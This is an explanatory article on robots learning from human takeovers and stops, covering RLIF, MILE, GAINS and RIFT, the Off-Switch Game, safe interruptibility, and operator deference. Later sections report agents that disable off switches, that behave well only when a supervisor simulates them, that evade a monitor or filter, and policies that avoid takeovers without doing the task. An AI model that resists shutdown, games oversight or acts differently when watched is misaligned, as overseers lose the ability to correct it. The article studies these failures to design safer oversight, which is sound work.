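Some operators can see that a plug is about to jam but don't know how to free it. If most of an operator's corrections are like this, the engineer can ignore the movements and train the policy to avoid whatever made the operator take over. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has intervened at a good moment, but a car that only copied the braking would keep driving into the same situation.

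### RLIF: penalising the step before a takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of −1 to the policy's last action before a takeover and 0 to every other action. The critic and the policy train on these rewards alone, so the engineer doesn't need a way to detect success.

The critic passes the penalty back to earlier actions. At a discount of 0.99, an action ten steps before the penalised one has a value of about −0.90 if it makes the takeover inevitable, while an action that avoids takeovers altogether has a value of 0. This is how the policy in RLIF learns not to tilt the plug in the first place. Q-OIL needs two critics to stop its bonus from spreading backwards in the same way.

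The operator's movements stay in the data with a reward of 0, so the critic may at first rate a clumsy correction as safe. If the policy then makes the same movement, the operator will probably take over again, and the penalty for that takeover will lower the rating.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated operators. A policy, often a poor one, supplied the corrections, and a separate value function determined when the operator stepped in. If the value function gave the operator's action a clearly higher value than the learned policy's, the operator took over with a probability of about 0.95. The table shows the results for the weakest operators, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

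| Task | Operator | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walk on two legs | 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hop on one leg | 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

RLIF far outperformed the operators it learned from. Imitation without interventions scored 54, 44 and 65 on the three tasks, so corrections from weak operators lowered HG-DAgger's performance overall. With the strongest operator, RLIF's advantage could disappear. On the walking task, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113 and RLIF 109.

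However, RLIF didn't learn from the weak operators alone. In these simulations, its buffer started with 10 to 50 attempts from expert datasets.

With a person supervising, RLIF trained a real robot arm on two tasks, starting from only five suboptimal demonstrations for each. It reached 100% success at fitting a peg into a tight hole after six rounds, or 20 minutes, and 95% at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds, with 20 trials per task.

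### When the operator's timing is poor

RLIF assumes that the operator knows when to step in, rather than that they act well. On two of the tasks, most of the benefit depended on this assumption and disappeared when takeovers were random, as the last column of the table shows.

Luo and colleagues also varied the quality of the value function that determined when the operator took over on the walking task. The weak operator in the table had an excellent value function. When they replaced it with a mediocre one, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67, and with a poor one it fell to 34. Even with corrections from a strong operator, poor timing reduced the score from 109 to 79. The headline results therefore apply to people who perform the task badly but judge well when to step in, and a novice who has misunderstood the task probably does both badly.

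Their theory also limits how much RLIF can lose. If the operator lets any shortfall smaller than δ pass, the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

$$\min\{\text{judge's shortfall},\ \text{operator's shortfall}\} + \frac{\delta\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where ε is how often the policy's action differs from the one the judge or the operator would choose, whichever is more often, and γ is the discount. At γ = 0.99 the last term is 100δε, so small faults that the operator tolerates can add up. The proof assumes that the operator's own way of doing the task would never prompt a takeover. That seems unlikely for someone who performs badly and judges well, because a good judge would object to their own performance.

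Later comparisons were less favourable to RLIF. When Teegavarapu and colleagues tested it with real operators, neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned within the available steps. The small number of steps may explain this, but so may the timing of the takeovers. If operators step in only after progress stalls, RLIF often penalises an action that was no worse than the others.

### MILE: learning when the operator does nothing

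RLIF gives every step without a takeover the same reward. But an operator who watches the arm twist the plug and doesn't take over also gives some evidence about the twist. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses this evidence by modelling how a person decides whether to intervene.

In their model, the operator has an action a in mind and a rough expectation, π̂, of what the robot will do. The operator doesn't see the robot's action before deciding. The probability of a takeover is

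$$\Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and c is the effort of intervening. People therefore step in when their own action seems much better than what they expect from the robot. MILE doesn't train a critic to supply Q. It assumes that better actions are more probable under the operator's policy, and uses differences in log-probability instead.

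Suppose there are two ways to twist the plug, and the operator would choose the right one 90% of the time. With c = 1, the model predicts that the operator takes over 81% of the time if they expect the policy to choose the wrong twist and 14% if they expect it to choose the right one. The operator is then about four and a half times as likely to do nothing when they expect the right twist as when they expect the wrong one. With c = 3, the takeover rates fall to 19% and 0.1%, so the operator usually does nothing either way. Inaction from a novice who is reluctant to touch the controller is therefore weak evidence about the policy.

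MILE trains two networks together, the policy and one that predicts what the operator expects the robot to do. The loss gives equal weight to predicting when takeovers happen and to copying the operator's actions during them. The policy also stands in for the operator in the timing model, so it learns from steps where nobody intervened. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume a noisy expert, and because MILE copies the operator's actions, it is a poor choice for an operator whose corrections are usually wrong.

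MILE needs little data. With 15 attempts on each of four simulated tasks, it matched or beat every comparison method. RLIF tied with it on peg insertion but was otherwise unreliable, possibly because it had too few samples. But the simulated operators decided when to intervene according to MILE's own model, which gave MILE an advantage. In a test on a real arm with a human operator, the starting policy had already trained on 120 demonstrations. After four rounds of three attempts each, MILE put a block through a closely fitting hole 80% of the time, while HG-DAgger, Sirius and intervention-weighted regression barely improved.

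In a study with ten people, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or a baseline that always predicted no takeover. The model uses only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people know what the robot is about to do. The participants watched three attempts by the policy beforehand, but a new employee may not get that chance.

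### GAINS: learning the spread of outcomes

If an operator's timing varies, the same movement in the same state may lead to a penalty on one attempt but not on the next. An ordinary critic averages the results, whereas GAINS, the August 2026 algorithm from the study of replayed failure videos, learns their distribution.

It gives a reward of +10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or the step before a takeover. On real robots, each ordinary step also subtracts 0.05. The success reward is ten times the penalty, so one needless takeover can't outweigh a successful attempt. Two critics each predict 25 *quantiles* of the total future reward, which divide the possible outcomes, ordered from worst to best, into equally likely groups. When the program computes training targets, it pools the 50 predicted values and discards the two highest, because critics tend to overestimate.

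While the robot collects data, the program samples several actions from the policy and compares only their worse outcomes. Suppose that pushing the plug in slowly always yields a total reward of 6. Pushing it in fast yields 10 in 70% of attempts and −1 in the other 30%, when the operator takes over and the attempt fails. The fast push has the higher average, 6.7. But the average over the worse half of its outcomes is

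$$\frac{0.3\times(-1) + 0.2\times 10}{0.5} = 3.4$$

so the program chooses the slow push. If it averaged the worst 90% of outcomes, the fast push would score 6.3 and win. *GAINS* uses the worst 50% or 70%, depending on the task, and reports that 90% slowed learning. On the cube task, a cut-off of 10% also slowed it, because the robot became too cautious.

GAINS had a 22% higher success rate than RLIF. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave RLIF the same success reward and safety penalty as GAINS. The gap was wider on a long task in which the robot pushes three boxes into place. GAINS succeeded 94% of the time on that task, RLIF 50% and HIL-SERL 27%. On two simpler tasks, picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, GAINS did about as well as AWAC, which copies actions with higher advantage more strongly.

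The researchers then disturbed the robot during the simulated tasks, for example by adding noise to its movements or forcing the gripper away from the cabinet handle. GAINS recovered and completed the task in 80.3% of attempts on average. That was 43% better than HIL-SERL and at least 11% better than every other comparison method.

On a real robot arm, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did badly with the USB plug, probably because the operator's view was partly blocked and the takeovers came late or at the wrong moments.

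In tests on the box task, removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. A critic that learned only averages also did clearly worse. The largest drop in success, 30.7%, came from undoing a change to the critic's loss function that lets it learn quickly from the rare +10 rewards. Some of GAINS's advantage therefore comes from better use of success rewards, which is unrelated to the operator's timing.

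These simulations tested imperfect timing but not poor corrections, because people decided when to intervene and trained expert policies supplied the actions. For the box task and a rope task, the researchers had trained those experts with GAINS, which may have biased the results in its favour.

GAINS also doesn't distinguish between the causes of a bad outcome. If a nervous novice keeps stopping a fast push that would have worked, and the attempts then fail, the critic learns the same spread of outcomes as it would for a dangerous push. Choosing actions by their worse outcomes then makes the policy avoid the fast push even sooner than it would with an ordinary critic.

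### How a policy can avoid takeovers without doing the task

GAINS also tested RLIF in its original form, without a success reward, on the cabinet task. It performed similarly to the modified version for about 3,000 steps and then got rapidly worse, because it was learning to avoid takeovers rather than to open the cabinet.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) explains why this happens. In its main example, the operator of a simulated moon lander steps in only if the lander descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid interventions by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away. Similarly, a robot arm whose operator steps in only when the plug hits the socket's rim can avoid every takeover by never approaching the socket.

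A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. The expected rate of takeovers is a weighted sum of those frequencies, so if two policies never cause a takeover, no blend of them does either. The policies with the lowest expected rate of takeovers form a face, or flat part of the boundary, of the set of all possible policies.

The size of this face depends on the operator. If the operator stops every departure from the best action, the face is a single point, and avoiding takeovers is the same as doing the task perfectly. If the operator objects to only one bad action in one state, the face contains nearly every policy that avoids that action, including many useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues call an operator more *informative* when the best and worst policies on the face differ less in true task performance.

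More data can't solve this problem, because every policy on the face explains the takeovers equally well. The program needs another rule for choosing between them, but the researchers prove that no such rule works for every task. RLIF's learning algorithm has a built-in rule of favouring varied actions, which in the limit amounts to doing the task with a reward of zero everywhere.

Earlier work avoided the problem by still using a reward to define the task. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019), emergency stops ended attempts that were no longer useful, which greatly reduced the data needed but slightly lowered final performance.

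### RIFT: anchoring to the prior policy

RIFT ("Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning"), the remedy from Pronovost and colleagues, chooses among policies by staying close to the prior policy, π₀. A lander that first learned from demonstrations already heads for the ground, even if it often lands too hard. The training objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)\;-\;\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

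where φ is the probability that the operator steps in after that action, and D_KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the prior policy's. The anchor weight ω sets how much that movement costs. RIFT uses only the fact that the operator stepped in, so an emergency-stop button is enough.

If the optimisation succeeds, the new policy can't cause more interventions than the prior one. The proof doesn't show that the policy will do the task better.

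For a decision with only one step, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}$$

Suppose the prior policy twists the plug clockwise with probability 0.8 and anticlockwise with probability 0.2. Clockwise is right, but a novice wrongly stops it 30% of the time and never stops the other twist. With ω = 1, the probability of clockwise becomes

$$\frac{0.8\,e^{-0.3}}{0.8\,e^{-0.3}+0.2} = 0.75$$

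so the wrong stops do little damage. With ω = 0.1, the exponent is −3 and the probability falls to 0.17. Only the difference between the two stopping rates matters. A novice who stopped both twists 30% of the time would leave the policy at 0.8.

A strong anchor preserves the prior policy's mistakes in the same way. The table adds two cases where clockwise is wrong and the operator stops it 90% of the time. Each entry is the probability that the policy chooses clockwise after training.

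| Clockwise is | Prior probability | Stopped | ω = 1 | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.80 | 30% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| wrong | 0.80 | 90% | 0.62 | 0.17 | under 0.01 |
| wrong | 0.99 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

At ω = 1, even an operator who stops the wrong twist every time can reduce the odds of that twist by a factor of at most about 2.7. If the prior policy was nearly certain to choose it, the arm will keep making the mistake however many times the operator stops it, because more stops make the estimate of φ more accurate but don't make φ larger.

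An engineer who knows both stopping rates can choose ω between these extremes. When the prior probability is 0.8, any ω between 0.22 and 0.65 keeps clockwise the more likely action if the operator wrongly stops it 30% of the time, and makes it the less likely action if the operator rightly stops it 90% of the time. But overturning a prior probability of 0.99 requires an ω below 0.20, which is too weak to protect the right action in the first row. If expert checks show that the prior policy is confidently wrong at one stage of the task, it would be better to retrain that stage on new demonstrations than to weaken the anchor everywhere.

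The engineer should also measure divergence from the original prior policy in every round of training. If they measure it from the previous round's policy instead, ten rounds at ω = 1 have the same effect as one round at ω = 0.1.

These values of ω don't carry over directly to a robot, where penalties accumulate over many steps and the penalty for moving away from the prior policy depends on how narrow that policy's distribution is. Pronovost and colleagues used ω = 0.001 for the lander. This small value still anchored the policy because they treated the prior policy as a very narrow distribution around its preferred action, which made the penalty per step 0.2 times the squared distance from that action. Moving half a unit away for 20 steps would add up to about the same penalty as one certain intervention. In their tests, results were nearly optimal across a tenfold to hundredfold range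 of ω, and the best value was lower when the operator was more informative.

When the program trains the critic, it should also add the critic's estimate for the next state after an emergency stop, as if the attempt had continued. If it counts the stop as the end of the task, the policy loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards, which acts as a large extra penalty. When the researchers counted stops this way and removed the intervention penalty entirely, the policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

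### RIFT with informative and weak operators

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF on the lander and two simulated walking robots. Their simulated operator stepped in when an action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold, and raising the threshold made the operator less informative. RLIF did well when the operator stopped even small mistakes, but it did worse as the threshold rose. RIFT improved on the prior policy across the range of thresholds, and its lead was largest when the operator was uninformative and the prior policy was good.

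They also added specific faults to the lander's operator. The table shows success rates.

| Operator's fault | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 62–66% | 99% |
| Steps in 32 time steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Fails to react in 90% of the steps that call for it | 45% | 99% |
| Wrongly stops 80% of good attempts | 47% | 92% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good attempts | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between runs, with margins of up to about 25 points, so the differences between its middle rows mean little. The delay result is much clearer. A delay of 32 steps is 1.6 seconds for an arm that acts 20 times a second. Wrong stops hurt RIFT more than missed stops because they also cut the attempt short, so there is no data on what would have followed.

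The test of missed interventions is easier than it looks because the simulated operator gets a new chance to react at every step. If a problem lasts 20 steps, the simulated operator has only a 12% chance of missing all of them, whereas a person who doesn't recognise the problem will miss every one.

RIFT also worked with some mistaken operator rules. When the operator objected to descent speeds that even an expert pilot used, the policy learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. But when the operator watched only the lander's horizontal movement, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground, because neither the operator nor the anchor had ruled that out.

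The anchor helps only if the prior policy contains information about the task that the operator's interventions don't already provide. A prior policy trained on the intervention signal alone landed successfully almost half the time, but RIFT barely changed its success rate because the policy contained no such additional information.

None of these experiments involved people, and apart from the added faults, the simulated operators judged the lander by an expert's standard. The experiments don't show what ω should be for a novice who consistently stops correct actions. They also don't show whether a policy trained to avoid interventions might learn to avoid supervision itself. That risk depends on how the system handles the operator's authority while it runs.

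## Obeying the operator while learning cautiously from them

Suppose the novice at the USB socket presses stop, and the engineer knows from records that this novice's stops are right six times in ten. The methods in the earlier sections use such a figure to set how much the policy learns from the stop. An engineer could also use it to decide whether the arm stops.

There is a good case for letting the robot arm overrule a novice operator. A system that copies every correction learns its operator's errors, and if it also obeys every command, it carries those errors out. Few people would want a self-driving car to give up control because a child pressed the wrong button.

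A system that discounts its operator's corrections decides for itself when to accept human control, based on estimates that may be what the operator is trying to correct. The more confident it is in wrong estimates, the more often it will overrule an operator who is right.

### A break-even point for deferring

Suppose the arm is about to push the plug in. The push is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and stopping is worth 0. The operator judges the push correctly with probability q. If the arm acts alone, the expected value is 2p − 1. If it waits for the operator's verdict, the expected value is

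$$pq - (1-p)(1-q) = p + q - 1$$

Deferring therefore beats acting alone when q exceeds p. At p = 0.7, acting alone is worth 0.40 and deferring to a 75%-reliable operator is worth 0.45, so the arm should defer. With equal stakes, deferring is better whenever more than half of the operator's stops are right, and 56% of this operator's stops would be.

The real corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded seem to pass this test narrowly. However, replacing an action isn't quite the same as stopping it, and the good and bad corrections may not have mattered equally.

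Suppose the system estimates p at 0.95 when the true value is 0.7, and the operator is 90% reliable. It calculates that acting alone is worth 0.90 and deferring 0.85, so it overrules the operator. The true values are 0.40 for acting alone and 0.60 for deferring.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a more general version of this choice. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Its goal is to maximise U, the action's value to the human, which the human knows but the robot doesn't. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the other two options.

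A perfectly rational human stops only harmful actions. Waiting for the human's decision therefore never leaves the robot worse off, and it helps if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so it will defer only if the human never makes a mistake.

To model a human who does make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the probability of approval, π(U), rise smoothly with the action's value:

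$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

A larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where π′ is how steeply approval rises with value, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the overrides were random.

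When β = 1, the human approves an action worth +1 about 73% of the time. If μ = 1 and σ = 1, the two terms are 0.18 and 0.30, so the robot acts without waiting. If σ rises to 2, they are 0.56 and 0.35, so it waits. The human is equally error-prone in both cases, so the robot's greater uncertainty alone changes its decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have the off switch, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, because it would defer more but be less useful. Their game is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about U elsewhere might have reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

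*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that uses a machine-learning model to learn the human's preferences. If the human is not fully rational, uncertainty in that model is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch enabled. A critic that outputs a single score for each action does not represent this uncertainty.

### When the robot's model of human preferences is wrong

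In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how obedience changes as a robot learns. At each step the human orders an action. The robot estimates from the orders so far how much the human cares about various features of an action, then takes the best action under that estimate. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order, and the *autonomy advantage* is its expected extra reward compared with always following orders.

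If the robot's model is correct, the optimal robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and it does better when the human makes mistakes. The advantage is eventually largest with the most error-prone humans, although it takes longer to appear because their orders are noisier evidence. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only optimal orders.

These results can reverse if the model omits something the human cares about. Suppose the arm's model includes only route length, and the operator orders a detour around a cup of coffee. If the model favours shorter routes, the detour never scores best, so the arm never follows the order, however often the operator repeats it. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant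 features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

A robot can infer the human's preferences by maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences that make the human's orders most probable. If such a robot misjudges how error-prone the human is, it rescales all the preferences together, which doesn't change the best action. If a robot also weighs the orders against prior beliefs, as the optimal robot does, the same mistake can change which action it chooses.

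Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys every order during a "burn-in" period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, the program checks whether preferences estimated from that order alone would lead the robot to choose the same action. With a complete model, the actions should almost always match. If they match less often, the robot stays obedient. The test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

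Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that a robot with a faulty model can still pass the test. Suppose a programming error makes the robot record a good action and a bad action as the same action. It will predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test and then carry out the bad action. If the good action was "shut down", the robot may ignore shutdown commands permanently.

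Carey's main example is a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. The error matters half the time and then causes a loss of 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 in a game where the most anyone can win is 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the command. If the engineer hard-codes obedience to the command, the human can achieve an average of +0.9, but hard-coding fails if the robot can take a route on which the command isn't available. Carey concludes that the shutdown function should be a small, separately verified module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and that the robot should have no incentive to remove it.

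Even the positive guarantees assume a good operator. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind will shut down when it should under four conditions. One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, a condition no novice meets.

### Interruptions that don't bias learning

A hard-coded override makes a robot obey, but the interruptions can still distort what it learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The shutdowns reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though nobody penalised it for being shut down.

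Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy instead of part of the task. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it ends up acting as though it will never be interrupted again. Whether it does depends on one detail of how the program updates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses the target

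$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

which takes the best next action, whatever actually happened next. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action the robot actually took. If the operator forced that action, the interruption lowers the estimated value of everything that led up to it. Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, but Sarsa becomes so if the program replaces the forced action with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

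Orseau and Armstrong's proof assumes that the reward is correct and that the robot keeps trying every action in every state, which is impossible if the operator always stops some actions. They therefore let the robot ignore some interruptions early on. In one of their schedules, the share of ignored interruptions can be as high as 14% at step 1,000 and 7% at step one million. That would be unacceptable for an emergency stop on a real robot arm. An engineer can instead give up the guarantee and accept that the policy may never learn the value of actions the operator always stops.

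In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four learners in two small grid worlds. In one, the robot could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random.

| Learner | What it learns from | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
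| Q-learning | Best next action | No | Yes |
| Modified Sarsa | Next action from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Next action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of each policy | Yes | No |

The learners that ignored the operator's overrides also ignored damage to their own control. For a robot arm, the equivalent would be a worn gripper that doesn't close when commanded. The solution is to store the executed action when the operator overrides the arm, but the action the policy commanded when the hardware fails. The fault then counts as part of the world, and the policy learns to allow for it.

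### Separating control from training

These results support a design in which the operator's commands always take effect immediately and only their weight in training depends on how reliable the operator is. The switch that gives the operator control is outside the learned networks, and no estimate of p or q can delay it. The program records each correction and later trains on it using the gain, imitation weight or critic the engineer chose.

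*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the control half of this design for AI agents in general, with overrides that operate outside the agent's reasoning and ways for people to slow, pause or redirect an agent as well as shut it down. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) describes a similar separation for a supervisor that forbids certain actions. The engineer can choose the Q-value update rule independently of the supervisor's design. But when the environment is unknown, the method provides no way to check in advance whether the restrictions will change which policy is best.

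Always obeying the 90%-reliable operator loses 0.05 per decision if p really is 0.95, but gains 0.20 if p is really 0.7. Obedience is therefore better on average if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the system is overconfident in this way. The loss grows with a less reliable operator, and at some point the engineer should give the controls to someone else. People should make such decisions, including keeping the switch away from the toddler, before the car leaves.

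Separating obedience from learning also doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn from a good correction. At a constant gain of 0.2, an operator has to make the same good correction four times to remove more than half of the error. The operator sees the arm obey every time and then make nearly the same mistake on the next attempt.

### How operators respond to repeated errors

People may not be that patient. In construction-style tasks, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that 90% of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), about 43% of people who repeatedly used an error-prone coffee robot disengaged, for example by walking away or looking at their phones. The same share reacted when the robot got past a step where it had failed before, so visible improvement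 can regain some attention. The reported percentages are all multiples of one-seventh, so this group may have been very small.

People's trust in a robot doesn't always keep falling as it makes more errors. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), younger adults trusted a care robot less after it began to make errors. Their trust recovered during a bathing task even though the errors continued, but not during a feeding task. Older adults' trust in the feeding robot didn't change significantly.

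None of these studies measured people whose corrections a program was deliberately discounting, so they can't show how large the gain should be to keep an operator engaged. Disengagement is still worth planning for, because an operator who has stopped watching leaves mistakes uncorrected, and some systems then treat those mistakes as approved behaviour. Other operators may over-correct, pushing the plug 4 mm when 2 mm is right because the last push had little effect. The program would then estimate that the operator is less reliable and discount the corrections further. An engineer can break this cycle by telling the operator that the arm has recorded a correction but will adopt it gradually.

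### Whether penalties teach a system to avoid supervision

If a system penalises interventions, as RLIF does, the policy can avoid the penalty without correcting its mistakes. RLIF's lander did so harmlessly by staying away from the ground. A more capable system might disable the operator's switch or act where the operator can't see it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) states the aim of building agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. If Q-OIL had only one critic, its bonus could cause the opposite fault by leading the policy to seek interruptions.

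The warehouse robot example shows that removing the penalty isn't always enough. Switching off learning during an interruption doesn't solve the problem either. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a robot might lock a door while exploring, find that its attempts then last longer and earn more reward, and learn to lock the door without ever representing the stop button.

The experiments confirm that this can happen in simulated environments. Besides the two learners that disabled the off switch, Langlois and Everitt describe an environment in which a supervisor simulates the policy before letting it act, and aborts the real attempt if the policy exploits a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the supervisor's simulation and exploited the flaw in the real attempt. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor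 kept stopping it. Q-learning earned less reward, but its behaviour made the flaw obvious.

Automatic supervisors can fail in similar ways. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a game-playing agent trained under a learned filter that blocked harmful actions. Late in training, the agent found a situation that the filter misjudged and began causing harm almost as often as an agent with no oversight. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that language models learned to evade a monitor when they were penalised each time it flagged them.

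The incentive to avoid interruption depends on how the system learns. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent in a grid world only on human choices between possible behaviours, with no reward for reaching the goal. After 50 queries, its policy never disabled the interruption mechanism in 100 trials. The humans in this method would never prefer a clip of the agent avoiding interruption, so the result also depends on their recognising avoidance.

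None of these experiments used a real robot arm with a person at the controls. An arm that can only move a plug has few ways to interfere with its operator, but it could still learn to work where the operator's view is blocked, or to move too fast for anyone to react. An engineer who penalises takeovers should therefore track the errors the operator misses as well as the takeovers. If takeovers fall but an independent review finds as many errors as before, either the policy has learned to avoid the operator's corrections or the operator has stopped watching.

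### Who sets the discount

Someone or something still has to decide how much each correction counts in training. Fixed limits are the easiest to inspect. For example, the engineer might require that no operator can move the policy more than halfway to a correction without review, and that no right correction can count for less than a tenth. The learned system can't change these limits, but they also stay the same when a novice improves.

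A supervisor can make that adjustment by reviewing corrections that the novice keeps repeating. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* similarly suggests that a robot should ask for human confirmation after repeated errors. Supervisor review takes an expert's time, and it fails if the supervisor learned from the same faulty instruction sheet as the novice.

Stop commands and corrections of style should have different limits because their stakes differ. If a bad push costs L instead of 1, deferring beats acting alone when

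$$L\,\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.95, the operator must be more than 95% reliable if L = 1, but only about 66% if L = 10. A novice's stop is therefore worth taking seriously in training when the push might break the socket, even if the same novice's advice to approach more slowly gets a small weight. Developers could do this without penalising the policy for being stopped, for example by blocking the movement in similar states until a supervisor has reviewed it.

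A learned system that sets the discount itself can adjust the weight for every state, as SiLRI does, but it can also confirm its own mistakes if it judges the operator by comparison with its own choices. Suppose the operator is right 90% of the time and the policy 70%, their errors are independent, and each state offers two choices. The operator and the policy will agree 66% of the time. If the system assumes that its policy is right 95% of the time, it will calculate from this agreement that the operator is only 68% reliable. Its overconfidence therefore makes it underrate the operator as well as overrate the policy.

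Task results or expert checks can correct the estimate of an operator's reliability, provided they don't come from the system being judged. A sensible division is to let the program adjust the weight of ordinary corrections within limits that a person sets, and to let only a person change those limits or how the program treats stop commands. If the estimate falls sharply, the program should alert the supervisor before it reduces the weight of the operator's corrections, because the estimate would also fall if the policy had become worse and the operator were right to object.

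## Testing whether mistakes persist, and undoing them

All of these settings depend on estimates of how reliable the operator is and how good the policy already is, and the estimates may be wrong. An engineer can check the settings directly by training the policy on deliberately wrong corrections and seeing how hard the damage is to undo.

### The test, in order

The test needs a few states where only one action works and the policy already takes it, such as three socket angles that each require a clockwise twist of the plug. It is best run in simulation, because a real arm that learns the wrong twist may break the socket.

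1. Save the policy, the critic and the buffers, and measure how often the arm succeeds with nobody at the controls.
2. Insert random mistakes. The operator takes over in the chosen states and makes errors that vary from one takeover to the next. Train as usual and measure again.
3. Return to the saved copy and insert the same number of systematic mistakes, all in the same direction.
4. Stop the mistakes and give right corrections, training as usual after each takeover. Count the takeovers until the old behaviour returns. This is the *restoration count*.
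5. Return to the saved copy and change the job so that a different action becomes right, for example by turning the socket upside down. Count the right takeovers until the policy learns the new action. This is the *teaching count*.
6. Make every measurement without human help. Include the corrected states, similar states where nobody intervened, and the whole task.

The engineer should train another copy for just as long with no mistakes inserted, because ordinary training can also change the behaviour. They should repeat everything with several random seeds.

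If the old behaviour counts as having returned when the policy succeeds in at least 18 of 20 unaided attempts, a policy whose true success rate is only 80% will pass about one time in five. An engineer who tests after every takeover and stops at the first pass will therefore often stop too soon. Requiring two passes in a row reduces the chance of a false pass to about 4% for any given pair of tests.

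### A cautious and a responsive setting

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The policy aims at the right position and succeeds if it is within 0.5 mm of it. Each wrong correction puts the plug 2 mm too far left. All corrections count equally, and the prior policy counts as much as w corrections. After a wrong corrections and b right ones, the error in millimetres is

$$\frac{2a}{a+b+w}$$

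The cautious setting has w = 20 and the responsive one has w = 1. The table also includes a policy with a constant gain of 0.2, which gives old corrections less weight over time. For the teaching count, the correct position moves by 2 mm.

| Setting | Wrong corrections that cause failure | Restoration count after ten wrong corrections | Teaching count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7 | 10 | 60 |
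| Responsive | 1 | 29 | 3 |
| Constant gain | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Judged by restoration count alone, the cautious setting is better than the responsive one, and an even more cautious setting would be better still. A policy that ignored its operator completely would have a restoration count of zero. The count is also zero at w = 30, because ten wrong corrections leave the policy within tolerance, but teaching it a new position then takes 90 right corrections.

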